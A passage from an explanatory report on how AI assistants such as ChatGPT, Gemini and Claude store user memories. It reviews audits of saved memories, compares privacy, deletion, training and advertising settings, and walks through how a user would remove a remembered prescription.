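People also change their minds about what they have told an assistant. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked 146 Americans to describe something they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. It sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. Some match the sensitive types of data that privacy laws list, but others, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, do not. The study shows that someone may need an assistant to use a fact now but object to it keeping that fact. A temporary chat would have met this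 need only if the user had chosen it before she started typing. Because the study included only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, it cannot show how often people want this.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants didn't want the system to have them or wanted to restrict who could use them.

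The researchers' own software produced these inferences, so they were not a sample of ChatGPT's memories. People who volunteer to inspect their own profile may also be unusually curious. Even so, the result counts against assuming that most users would be horrified by a profile they had never approved, and many might have agreed to it if asked.

Users of AI companions can care as much about when a companion brings up a memory as about the memory's content. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) complained that their companion "cannot tell which memories fit which moment". In one role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death scene to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. *Before Bringing It Up* treats a user's attempt to close or restart a conversation as evidence of how far they expect its contents to carry over. On that view, the people who open a new chat to "reset" ChatGPT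 are expressing a wish about what carries over, even if they misunderstand how its memory works.

### Three audits of saved memories

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored about its users, which interviews about people's beliefs can't show. Their data came from 80 people who had used their GDPR right to obtain a copy of their ChatGPT data and then donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so the sample leaves out occasional users. Sixty-five participants had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

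*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a June 2026 blog post by Garimella, analysed 12,112 memories from 766 users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) studied 179,057 conversations by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, of whom 766 had memories. The two audits almost certainly use the same donated data, since both have 766 users with memories, began with more than 1,200 donors and cite the same earlier paper about the collection. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had studied different people.

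| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| Unit of analysis | 2,050 memories | 7,051 memory logs, grouped by conversation | 12,112 memories |
| Test for a request | Keywords | Keywords in four languages, allowing for misspellings | Not explained |
| Share requested | 4.1% | 4.64% | 0.6% |
| Model that labelled the contents | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |

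The gap between 4.64 and 0.6 percent is surprising if the users are the same. Part of it could arise because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts memories, and one conversation can produce several memories. But 4.64 percent of the logs is about 327 conversations. Even if each contained only one requested memory, those would be 2.7 percent of Garimella's 12,112 memories, more than four times Garimella's 0.6 percent.

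The rest of the gap probably comes from how each audit recognised a request. Zaman and Hoque searched the user's message just before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" and "save to memory". Garimella does not explain in the post how requests were counted. If GPT-5 was given only the memories, it would have missed most requests, because a memory the user asked for looks like any other.

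Keyword searches can also count sentences that aren't requests and miss ones that are. Dash and colleagues' list included "note that" and "store", so "Note that the flat has no lift" could count as a command to remember. "From now on, answer in British English" contains none of the listed words, although the user plainly wants the instruction to last. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general finding is fairly safe. Even if users had requested three times as many memories as the keyword searches found, ChatGPT would still have written more than 85 percent of all memories without a command.

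Users who gave no command to save something may still have been willing to have it saved. Some, like the underwater photographer, may tell an assistant things so that it can use them later. Others may have seen the "Memory updated" notice that ChatGPT displayed after saving a note, and kept the note because they were happy with it. The donated files do not show who read these notices. Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that the notice did not always appear, so even an attentive user could have missed some memories.

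The audits therefore show that people rarely authorised memories one by one. They do not show whether a particular user had agreed to automatic saving in general, which depends on what she knew when she left the feature on. Given the beliefs that Zhang, Ma and colleagues recorded, some users probably had not agreed to it.

### What the memories contain

In Garimella's analysis, about 65 percent of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user liked to work, such as a taste for short replies or an interest in learning Mandarin. Names appeared in 14.6 percent of memories. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 percent of the memories they studied, and names in 41 percent of those, or about 11 percent of all memories. The two samples are independent and come largely from different countries, so the similar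 rates for names make both estimates more credible.

The figures for sensitive information look much harder to reconcile. Garimella classified 0.7 percent of memories as highly sensitive, Dash and colleagues found special-category data in 7 percent, and Zaman and Hoque labelled 41 percent of their memory logs as health disclosures. The highest and lowest figures almost certainly come from the same group of people, so the difference must lie mostly in the definitions. Garimella's category covers topics such as addiction, domestic violence and immigration status. A note about a sprained knee would fall outside it but would be health data under the GDPR. Zaman and Hoque's definition is broader still, because it includes a user's age or job when they mention it as background to a health question.

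Only 7 percent of the memories in Dash and colleagues' sample contained special-category data, but 54 percent of the users with memories had at least one such memory, and 35 percent had one about their health. Each user had about 32 memories on average. If everyone had exactly 32 and the sensitive ones were distributed at random, about nine in ten users would have had at least one. The lower figure of 54 percent suggests that sensitive memories are concentrated in some people's profiles, either because those people confide more or because they have many more memories than average.

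Dash and colleagues also classified 52 percent of the memories as psychological, meaning they described a mental state. Most of these were less intimate than the label suggests, since nearly three quarters recorded a desire, a category that includes everyday preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14 percent of the psychological memories, or about 7 percent of all memories. Some of those were clearly intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

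A few memories held information that hardly anyone would choose to store. Garimella found two working credentials copied word for word. One was a username and password from a student's database homework, and the other was a token that would have given anyone access to the user's account with an analytics service. Another memory listed six drugs, most with their doses. These cases are rare, but a stolen password can do more harm than many notes about writing style.

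Language models assigned all these labels, and they make errors. When Dash and colleagues checked a sample of 100 memories for personal and special-category data, two human annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time but with GPT-4o only 74 percent on average. Such errors matter most for small categories. If the model wrongly flagged 3 percent of the memories that contained no special-category data, those mistakes would make up about two fifths of the 7 percent. Garimella's analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10, and Garimella calls it a first pass that may not be fully correct.

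### Whether memory favours risky health details

Zaman and Hoque's tables give little support for their argument that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information, turning passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Their argument implies that a user's memories give a more alarming picture of her health than her chats do.

The table below compares the chats with the memory logs. Where Zaman and Hoque give a figure only as a share of health disclosures, the table shows it recalculated as a share of all chats or all logs, because the model labelled a much larger proportion of the logs than of the chats as disclosures.

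| | Chats | Memory logs |
|---|---|---|
| High or extreme risk score | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Any risk score above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Labelled as a health disclosure | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.13% | 4.66% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of everything | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Symptoms, as a share of everything | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Named doctors, clinics or hospitals, as a share of everything | 1.8% | 2.7% |
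| Record numbers and similar identifiers, as a share of everything | 0.35% | 0.96% |

The share of high-risk material is nearly the same in both. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness, HIV or substance use, make up a smaller share of the health disclosures in memory, but their share of the total hardly changes, so they seem to be neither overrepresented in memory nor filtered out. Symptoms are less common in memory. The figures in the bottom two rows rise, which fits Zaman and Hoque's claim, but they are based on only 255 memory logs.

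The labels also contradict one another. Zaman and Hoque instructed the model to score a text as "no risk" if it contained no personal health data. The model labelled 2,899 memory logs as health disclosures but scored only 1,291 logs above "no risk". At least 1,608 logs, more than half of the supposed disclosures, must therefore have been labelled both a health disclosure and "no risk". For the chats, the same calculation gives a minimum of 337 contradictions in 38,165 disclosures, or less than 1 percent.

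The most likely explanation is that memories lack the surrounding conversation. A user might write "I am a 34-year-old teacher" in a chat before asking about back pain. The stored version, "User is a 34-year-old teacher", could have come from any conversation, but the model may still have labelled it as background to a health question. Such details make up 62 percent of the health disclosures in memory. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 cases by hand and found the model 94 percent accurate, but that overall figure does not explain contradictions on this scale.

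A better test would compare each memory with the conversation that produced it. The paper's examples suggest that the time limit is often lost. One memory reads, in part, "User experiences a persistent dry cough". It still describes a symptom rather than a diagnosis, but like the antidepressant note, it has no end date. A handful of examples cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers had a model replace identifying details in them to protect the donors.

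The figures in the first row are nearly equal, which weakens Zaman and Hoque's argument but is still a problem for OpenAI. The company had promised to steer ChatGPT away from such details. If it had succeeded, high-risk health information should have been much rarer in the memories than in the chats.

### How closely memories follow the user's words

A memory can be wrong as well as sensitive. Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. If a user wrote "My sister has depression", the false memory "User has depression" would score well, because two of its three words appear in that message.

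The result also depends on how much text the researchers searched. Overlap was 47 percent when they searched only the message that triggered the memory, 63 percent when they added the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, and 84 percent when they also included other conversations and older memories. Because the last figure includes older memories, a mistake in one could count as support for a later memory that repeated it.

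GPT-4o's judgements are more informative because the model assessed whether each memory followed from the user's messages. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 of the cases and largely agreed with its ratings. The unsupported share may be slightly too high because some memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given.

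For a user with 32 memories, these rates would mean about four or five inferences and three notes with weak or no support. Many would do little harm. For example, when one man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy by changing his diet. But users have no particular reason to look for a note about something they never said, so they are less likely to correct it than a fact they remember sharing.

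### Information about other people

Garimella found identifying information about other people in 703 memories, or 5.8 percent. These memories belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of those with any memories. The information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. The note about Daniel's drinking is invented, but memories like it are fairly common.

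People disagree about whether it is acceptable to share other people's information. Some participants in the 2023 interviews were more careful with other people's data than with their own, and one explained, "That's not my decision to make." Another had shared research data containing people's full names and personal experiences. She considered this acceptable because her purpose wasn't commercial, but she disliked the idea of someone else giving an AI information about her. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and found personal details about both the users and other people.

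The GDPR gives rights to anyone whose personal data a company processes, whether or not they have an account, so in principle Daniel could ask OpenAI what it holds about him. Garimella therefore overstates the legal gap in writing that third parties like Daniel cannot request deletion and that the GDPR has no clean equivalent for their situation. In practice, Daniel would first have to suspect that a memory exists, and OpenAI would have to find it in a friend's profile and work out which Daniel it concerns.

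### How memories can identify a user

Ordinary details can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of three memories about a user: he is in Berlin, he is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and his wife Maria is pregnant. To use invented numbers, suppose a city has 3 million residents, 2,000 of them work for a certain company, and 60 of those have a certain job. If one in 50 of those 60 has a wife called Maria, about one person fits.

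Of the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83 percent at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3 percent, or 13 people, at high risk. The high-risk profiles had combinations such as a name with an address or phone number. These ratings are a model's estimates, and Garimella does not report trying to identify anyone from their memories. The post also does not define medium risk precisely enough to show how hard it would be to identify someone, so the 83 percent should not be read as the share of users a stranger could find.

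OpenAI usually already has the account holder's email address or phone number, so it gains little from being able to identify her from her stored memories. The danger arises mainly if someone else gets them, for example through a data breach. Removing her name from the file would then give her little protection. Someone trying to identify her would also have much less to read than in her full chat history, because the system has already picked out the lasting facts.

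### What OpenAI told users at the time

Zaman and Hoque describe a stark disconnect between these findings and OpenAI's public statements. They quote a help page from around February 2026 on which OpenAI told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", and said they could teach it something new just by saying it. Someone who read only that passage could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT stored what she told it to.

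But OpenAI had disclosed automatic saving. The version of the help page that Dash and colleagues consulted on January 23, 2026 stated that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask", so the finding that users requested few of their memories is consistent with OpenAI's policy. The dispute is about what "control" means. Users could inspect and delete memories afterwards, but for the most part they did not decide beforehand what ChatGPT would save. The help page gave them little reason to notice the difference between these two kinds of control.

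OpenAI's statements about sensitive data are harder to defend. The same help page stated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively, and a leaked copy of the model's instructions, which Dash and colleagues cite, listed health, race and religion as examples. About 144 of the memories they studied (7%) contained special-category data, but the keyword search found only 84 requests to save memories of any kind. Even if all 84 concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories without a detected request. Labelling errors and requests that the keyword search missed could account for some of these, but they would have to be common to account for all 60.

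By June 2026, according to Garimella, OpenAI had changed its help page to warn that sensitive information might appear in memory if users shared it, and to point them to the memory controls and temporary chat. The new wording is more candid about what the system does, but it also leaves more responsibility with users, some of whom believe that everything disappears at the end of a chat.

All three audits cover the older system of separate notes. Zaman and Hoque call their subject background synthesis and open with OpenAI's description of dreaming, but their data also consists of these notes. They acknowledge that the older system was no longer the default by September 2026. The new system will be harder to audit in the same way, because a synthesised profile may not trace back to a single message. Zaman and Hoque also report that, as far as they know, the current ChatGPT export no longer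 includes memory entries, though users in the EU can still ask OpenAI for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR.

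## Memory settings and defaults in the main assistants

The best evidence on the memory systems now in use is what the companies publish about their settings. Their help pages describe how memory is meant to work, but the health notes in the audits show that it doesn't always work that way. The pages are more reliable on simpler matters, such as which switches exist.

The table compares personal accounts on three of the most widely used assistants, based on pages that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published by late 2026.

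| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Not stated on OpenAI's memory page | Memory of past chats on, connected apps off | Memory on, sensitive topics off |
| What feeds memory | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps | Past chats, instructions, connected apps, chats imported from other assistants | Chats, tasks in Claude Cowork, requests to remember |
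| What the user can see | A memory summary that may omit details, and sources under some answers | A memory summary, officially for paying adults in the US | A list of every topic Claude remembers |
| Sensitive topics | May appear in memory | Gemini may use them | Left out unless the user opts in |
| Keeping one chat out | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off for that chat |
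| Deleting a chat | Saved memories from it can remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise answers | Memories from it remain |
| Training | Allowed while a separate setting is on | Allowed while the setting that stores chats is on | Not covered on Anthropic's memory page |

### What is on from the start

Claude's memory is on by default for free and paid individual plans. Google has also turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default as it has launched the feature in successive markets.

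OpenAI doesn't state the default memory setting for personal accounts. It does say that its rebuilt memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in company workspaces that handle regulated data, which it would have little reason to mention if memory were off by default for everyone. OpenAI also warns those customers not to enter patients' health information while using the feature, because its contract for handling such records doesn't cover it. A nurse therefore has to choose to use this memory at work, while a patient who types her own prescription at home probably starts with memory on.

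Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini would read a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches only if she turned this on. He describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing his car's number plate, which Gemini found in one of his photos. The user makes a real decision, but it can be very broad, because the setup card that Google describes offers "Connect all" beside "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". To connect Google Photos, she must also let Google group pictures by face and tell it which face is hers.

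Google relies on consent as its legal ground for Gemini's memory in the EU and the UK, where leaving a setting alone doesn't count as consent. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the setting as on by default, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe. PPC Land dates the start of the UK launch to April 29, 2026. Google may show each user a screen asking them to agree before the setting takes effect, but its UK announcement mentions only a switch for turning memory off. If there is no such screen, the default doesn't meet the requirement for consent.

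### What the user can see

Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears in a list called Topics, where the user can open, rewrite or delete each entry. If a detail such as an antidepressant the user mentioned isn't listed there, it should not be in Claude's memory.

A ChatGPT user can't draw that conclusion from her memory summary. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. A prescription could easily count as unsuitable. Under some answers, she can also open a Sources panel that lists past chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to the answer. This panel may also be incomplete, and it appears only after ChatGPT has used the information. In the wine example, she could find out where the remark about alcohol came from, but her colleague would already have read it.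 ChatGPT omits the panel when a user shares a conversation through a link.

Gemini users waited longest for an overview of what the assistant remembers about them. Google began rolling out a memory summary in November 2026, more than a year after it started switching on memory of past chats. Before that, users could ask Gemini what it had stored about them, but Ellis (2026) found in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that the answers were inconsistent and often incomplete. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the new page as sorting details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. The page is officially for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, but Keverenge and Ellis each opened it in a browser on a free account outside the US. Access is therefore wider in practice, though people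 who rely on Google's eligibility rules may never look for the page.

The summary is also only in English. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the entry was in English. Someone who chats in Afrikaans because her English is poor would still have to check her profile in English.

### Health and other sensitive topics

Of the three, only Claude leaves sensitive topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity out of its memory unless the user opts in. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user opt in. Once she has opted in, she sees a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Older versions of the mobile app can't display these notices, so Claude saves nothing sensitive from them. If she later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it already has.

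Anthropic also bars government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status from memory, even when the user asks Claude to save them. A rule like this would keep out some of the worst items an audit could find, but Anthropic doesn't mention passwords, which were among the worst items one audit found in ChatGPT. Claude is also designed to save nothing from a chat in which it has used the user's linked financial accounts.

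Anthropic's rule is easy to apply to the antidepressant, but other cases are less clear. The rule refers to "your health", while Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes the people in a user's life, so a note about Daniel's drinking could fall under either. There are published audits of ChatGPT's memories but none of Claude's, so it isn't known how well the exclusion works. OpenAI made a similar commitment about health in 2024, but ChatGPT still saved many health details.

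Google leaves users to protect their own sensitive information. It warns that Gemini may use such information from their chats to personalise answers, and suggests a temporary chat for anything they don't want it to remember. Woodward adds that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about health, though it will discuss the subject if asked. Avoiding such assumptions might have prevented the scene with the wine, but it doesn't limit what Gemini stores, and Ellis lists health among the details a memory summary can show. OpenAI's current advice is similar to Google's.

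### Keeping one chat out of memory

Each company lets users have a conversation that leaves nothing in memory. Two also offer controls that look similar but do less.

| Control | Draws on existing memory | Adds to memory | Stays in chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | The user chooses at the start | No | Only if she saves it |
| Gemini: temporary chat | No | No | No, but Google keeps it for 72 hours |
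| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off for one chat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude: incognito chat | Not stated | No | No |
| Claude: memory off for one chat | No | No | Yes |

Gemini's second control is the easiest to misunderstand. Turning off Personal Intelligence, Google's name for its personalisation features, in a chat stops Gemini from using information it already has about the user there. Gemini can still use what the user types in that chat to personalise another chat, even though the user might reasonably think the conversation was private.

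A Claude chat with memory off creates no memories, but it stays in the user's history, and on paid plans Claude can find it when searching past chats from another conversation. For example, a question about wine could lead Claude to search past chats and find one where the user mentioned an antidepressant. An incognito chat avoids this. Employees have more reason for caution, because on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans the organisation's owners can still export incognito chats, and Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days.

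ChatGPT's temporary chat is unusual because it can use the user's profile without adding to it. The photographer could ask about a medical problem that affects his diving and still get an answer that takes his equipment into account. But if he saves the chat because the answer was useful, it becomes an ordinary chat and can add to memory.

Most of these controls require users to decide at the start of a chat. ChatGPT users can't change their choice about existing memories once a temporary chat begins, and Claude users can't change the memory setting after the first message. Gemini users can turn off personalisation partway through, though Gemini can still read the earlier part of the chat. People rarely know at the start what they will disclose. The woman who couldn't sleep might open an ordinary chat to ask about coffee in the evening, and mention the antidepressant only when the assistant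 asks about other possible causes.

### What happens when memory is off

Users can switch off Claude's memory by pausing or resetting it. Pausing keeps the existing entries but stops Claude from using them or adding more, while resetting permanently deletes them all. Conversations held during a pause are not added to memory, even after the user turns memory back on.

Claude and ChatGPT differ in how they treat chats from a period when memory was off. Suppose someone turns memory off during three months of treatment for an illness, then turns it back on. Claude's memory will not include those months, but ChatGPT may draw on any chats still in her history, including those about the treatment. To prevent this, she would have to delete those chats before turning memory back on, which she has little reason to expect if she thinks the setting controls only what ChatGPT records at the time.

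Some ChatGPT accounts have two memory switches. Turning off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT has learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days but leaves saved memories in place. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history". Users can therefore keep only their saved memories, which they can read one by one, but they can't keep only what ChatGPT has learned from past chats.

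Turning off personalisation doesn't stop every use of what someone has typed. OpenAI may still use limited context for safety and security in what it calls rare, high-risk situations, even in a temporary chat. Google uses chats to protect people and its services, sometimes with human reviewers, whatever the user's settings. There are good reasons for such exceptions. For example, a person who seems close to suicide may need an assistant to consider what she wrote earlier. But OpenAI doesn't define the high-risk situations on its memory page, so users can't tell whether their own conversations might qualify.

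If the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account turns memory off for everyone, Claude stops using members' stored memories but doesn't delete them. Members can't view or delete them until the owner turns memory back on, which also lets Claude use them again.

### Memory and training

OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training. A user with a personal account can leave ChatGPT's memory on and turn off "Improve the model for everyone", the setting that allows training. OpenAI does not train on content from its business and education products by default.

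Google ties Gemini's memory to model training. Its Keep Activity setting, which is on by default for adults, stores a user's chats in her Google account. While the setting is on, Google may use the chats to train its models, and human reviewers may read some of them. Gemini's memory relies on these stored chats, so a user who wants Gemini to remember from one chat to the next that she is a vegetarian must also let Google use her chats for training. Turning Keep Activity off prevents both, but it also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Maps, Google Photos, Spotify and several other services.

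An assistant can remember a user's diet without the company training a model on it, as OpenAI's separate settings for memory and training show. Google ties the two together, which makes it harder in Europe for the company to show that users consented freely.

According to Woodward, Google doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. It trains on prompts and answers after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data, so a photo of the number plate stays out of training, though the request to find it may be included. Google also excludes audio and video from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, unless the user opts in, but it doesn't exclude the transcripts.

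### From notes on request to automatic saving

Of the main assistants, Gemini moved most clearly from remembering on request to remembering by default. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your love for pickleball* reports that in November 2024 Google began letting users have Gemini save facts about their work and interests. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car." In February 2025 Google also let Gemini draw on paying subscribers' earlier conversations. Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, presented this as a way to avoid starting over.

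That August, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced a larger change, a setting that lets Gemini learn users' preferences from their conversations over time and is on by default. Google first released the setting in a few countries with one model. It later turned it on for all users in Canada, and 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that it started reaching free users around the world in February 2026. Britain and the rest of Europe followed. In June, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026), Gemini Live, the spoken version, gained access to the same memories.

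Someone who subscribed to Gemini in London at the end of 2024 and never changed a setting would have gone from an assistant that saved what she told it to save to one that learns from her past chats. The change required no action from her, though she could have objected at any point.

ChatGPT changed less, because it could save notes without being asked from the start. After OpenAI introduced dreaming, ChatGPT could draw on a larger share of a user's history without being told to. OpenAI lets some users go back to the older list of saved memories, which is easier to check, though the audits found that users had requested very little of what was on it.

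Claude's memory now covers the people and places in a user's life as well as their work. What Claude learns in a project is also available in the user's other chats unless they change a setting. The older version, which a few organisations still use, focuses on work and keeps each project's memory separate. In most organisations created since October 31, 2026, memory is on by default for each member. In older organisations, it is off until the member turns it on.

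Anthropic also changed what deleting a chat does. Under the older system, Claude's summary dropped the contents of a deleted chat within 24 hours. Now memories from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them separately. This may be a side effect of replacing the single summary with separate topics, which are easier to read and correct. But people generally expect deleting a chat to remove the memories drawn from it, and the older system came closer to doing that.

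Some companies have also moved towards asking users. Claude has an opt-in for sensitive topics, and Google did not carry old permissions over to Personal Intelligence for people who had already connected Gmail or Photos to Gemini. Their connections kept working for simple lookups, but when they began to set up Personal Intelligence, Google switched the connections off and had them choose again. It could have done the same when it extended Gemini's memory to past chats.

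The companies seem most likely to ask permission when information comes from outside the assistant, such as from an inbox, or belongs to a category widely recognised as sensitive. They do not ask permission for information from ordinary chats, although people type things there that they would never put in an email.

### Removing the antidepressant

Suppose the user from the wine example now wants to delete every trace of her prescription. She mentioned it once, in the chat about her sleep. The assistant repeated it in a second chat, in its answer about wine, and has also stored a note about it. She never asked the assistant to remember anything, uploaded no files and connected no apps.

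| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to visit | 3: chat history, memory summary, saved memories | 2: chat history, memory summary | 1: chat history, plus Topics if she opted in to sensitive topics |
| Other places that could hold the fact | Uploaded files, connected apps | Saved instructions, connected apps, public links to shared chats | Project memory |
| What may remain | A log of the deleted saved memory, for up to 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | No period given for personal accounts |

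In ChatGPT, she should probably delete the relevant chats first. A background process reads past conversations, so a detail she removes from the summary could return from a chat she hasn't deleted yet. She then has to check both the summary and the list of saved memories. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so it is worth checking again a few days later. Even if the detail no longer appears in the summary, it may still be stored, because the summary can omit things.

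Two of ChatGPT's options sound more thorough than they are. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the antidepressant, but doesn't delete the chat or any other source. It would suit someone whose only worry is that the subject might come up again at dinner. "Delete and turn off memory" removes all the remembered information shown in the summary, but leaves the chats.

To stop Gemini from using a past chat, Google tells users to delete it. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* confirms that this also removes the chat from the activity stored in the user's account. Users who have access to the memory summary should still check it.

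Ellis tested such a removal by typing "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Afterwards Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it still had a record that the user had changed something about cats. If the same thing happened after "Remove the fact that I take an antidepressant", that record would reveal nearly everything the user wanted to hide. Ellis tried this with only one fact, and editing the summary directly instead of typing a request might leave less behind.

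She can't delete Google's copies of the chats that human reviewers have read. Google disconnects these copies from her account before sending them to its service providers, and keeps them for up to three years even if she deletes her own. Her settings don't show whether a reviewer saw the chat about her sleep. Disconnecting the chats from her account protects her less if she typed her name, her employer or other details that identify her.

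Claude requires the least work under its default settings, since it should never have stored the prescription. It would then have had no note to use in the wine answer, and deleting the sleep chat should be enough. If she had opted in to sensitive topics, she would also need to delete the entry under Topics or turn off the setting, which removes all sensitive entries. Checking Topics makes sense either way, in case the exclusion failed.

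If OpenAI or Google has already used the sleep chat to train a model, deleting it from her history doesn't undo that. A model is unlikely to repeat one person's prescription, especially if the company filtered the text, but she has no way to check.

If her pharmacy had emailed her about the prescription and Gmail was connected, Gemini could find it in that email even after she had deleted every chat, so Google tells users both to delete the chats and to disconnect the app. If she deleted the email instead, Gemini's answers might not reflect the change until days later. Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops future access but does not remove conversations that have already used the email. If she had switched assistants using Google's import tool, which can take in a whole chat history, she would have to delete the information at both companies.

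Google deletes stored Gemini activity, including chats, after 18 months by default. Users can shorten this period to three months, lengthen it to 36 or turn automatic deletion off. Instructions that a user has asked Gemini to save stay until the user deletes them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a comparable deletion default for personal accounts on its memory page.

A trace that doesn't mention the antidepressant is the hardest to remove. If background synthesis had produced a sentence saying that she was going through a difficult time, searching for the drug's name wouldn't find it. She would have to recognise that the sentence came from what she had deleted, and ChatGPT's summary might not show it to her.

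## When remembered information is put to new uses

An assistant can use remembered information for a purpose other than the one the user gave it for, which is called purpose drift. The woman in the wine example mentioned her antidepressant to get help with her sleep, so the warning about alcohol was a small case of purpose drift. A new purpose isn't necessarily wrong. The warning was useful, and so was the extra vaccination that ChatGPT suggested based on a traveller's old lab results.

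Someone who accepted memory for its convenience may not have consented to a new use of the remembered information. She probably thought she was agreeing to something like "it remembers things so that I don't have to repeat myself". That agreement covers a restaurant recommendation, but not obviously an advertisement, an email to her manager or evidence in a lawsuit.

### Advertising

Meta (2025) announced that, starting December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose which ads, posts and reels they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta compares this to learning from a reel the person posted or a page they liked. But people post and like things partly for others to see, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a trail usually just wants information about it.

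Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads, but it doesn't say whether it uses them to recommend posts. Users can adjust what they see, but the notice lists no setting that keeps AI chats out of the system entirely. Users who kept chatting after the notice accepted the change only by continuing to use the service.

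OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current chat helps determine which ad appears, and past chats and memories can too if ad personalisation is on. A separate switch lets users keep memory on without having it used for ads. OpenAI doesn't state whether personalisation is on by default in the US, though its sample screenshot shows both switches on. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes the memory option as greyed out on an account with memory off.

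OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never receive chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. It also keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics. That rule limits where an ad can appear, not which memories help to choose it. An ad chosen partly from a memory about insomnia might still comply if it appeared beside a chat about mattresses. OpenAI doesn't say on this page whether it excludes such memories.

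European users get a clearer choice. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) dates the launch of ads there to late August. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, published as the ads arrived, reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before it personalises ads. Until they do, it selects ads using the current topic, general location and device type. For these generic ads, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. A user who declines personalisation keeps the same service, so her choice is reasonably free. She can also remove ads without paying, but she then gets fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation.

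A user who wants an assistant to remember her diet hasn't thereby agreed to let it choose food ads for her based on that information. Advertising isn't part of what makes memory convenient, since people on ChatGPT's Plus plan have memory and see no ads. One could fairly argue for ads in general because anyone using a free assistant knows it has to be funded somehow, but that argument doesn't extend to using memory to choose the ads.

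Google said on its Gemini privacy page in 2025 that it did not use people's Gemini conversations to show them ads, and promised to tell them clearly if that changed. This is a narrower commitment than a promise never to use the conversations for ads.

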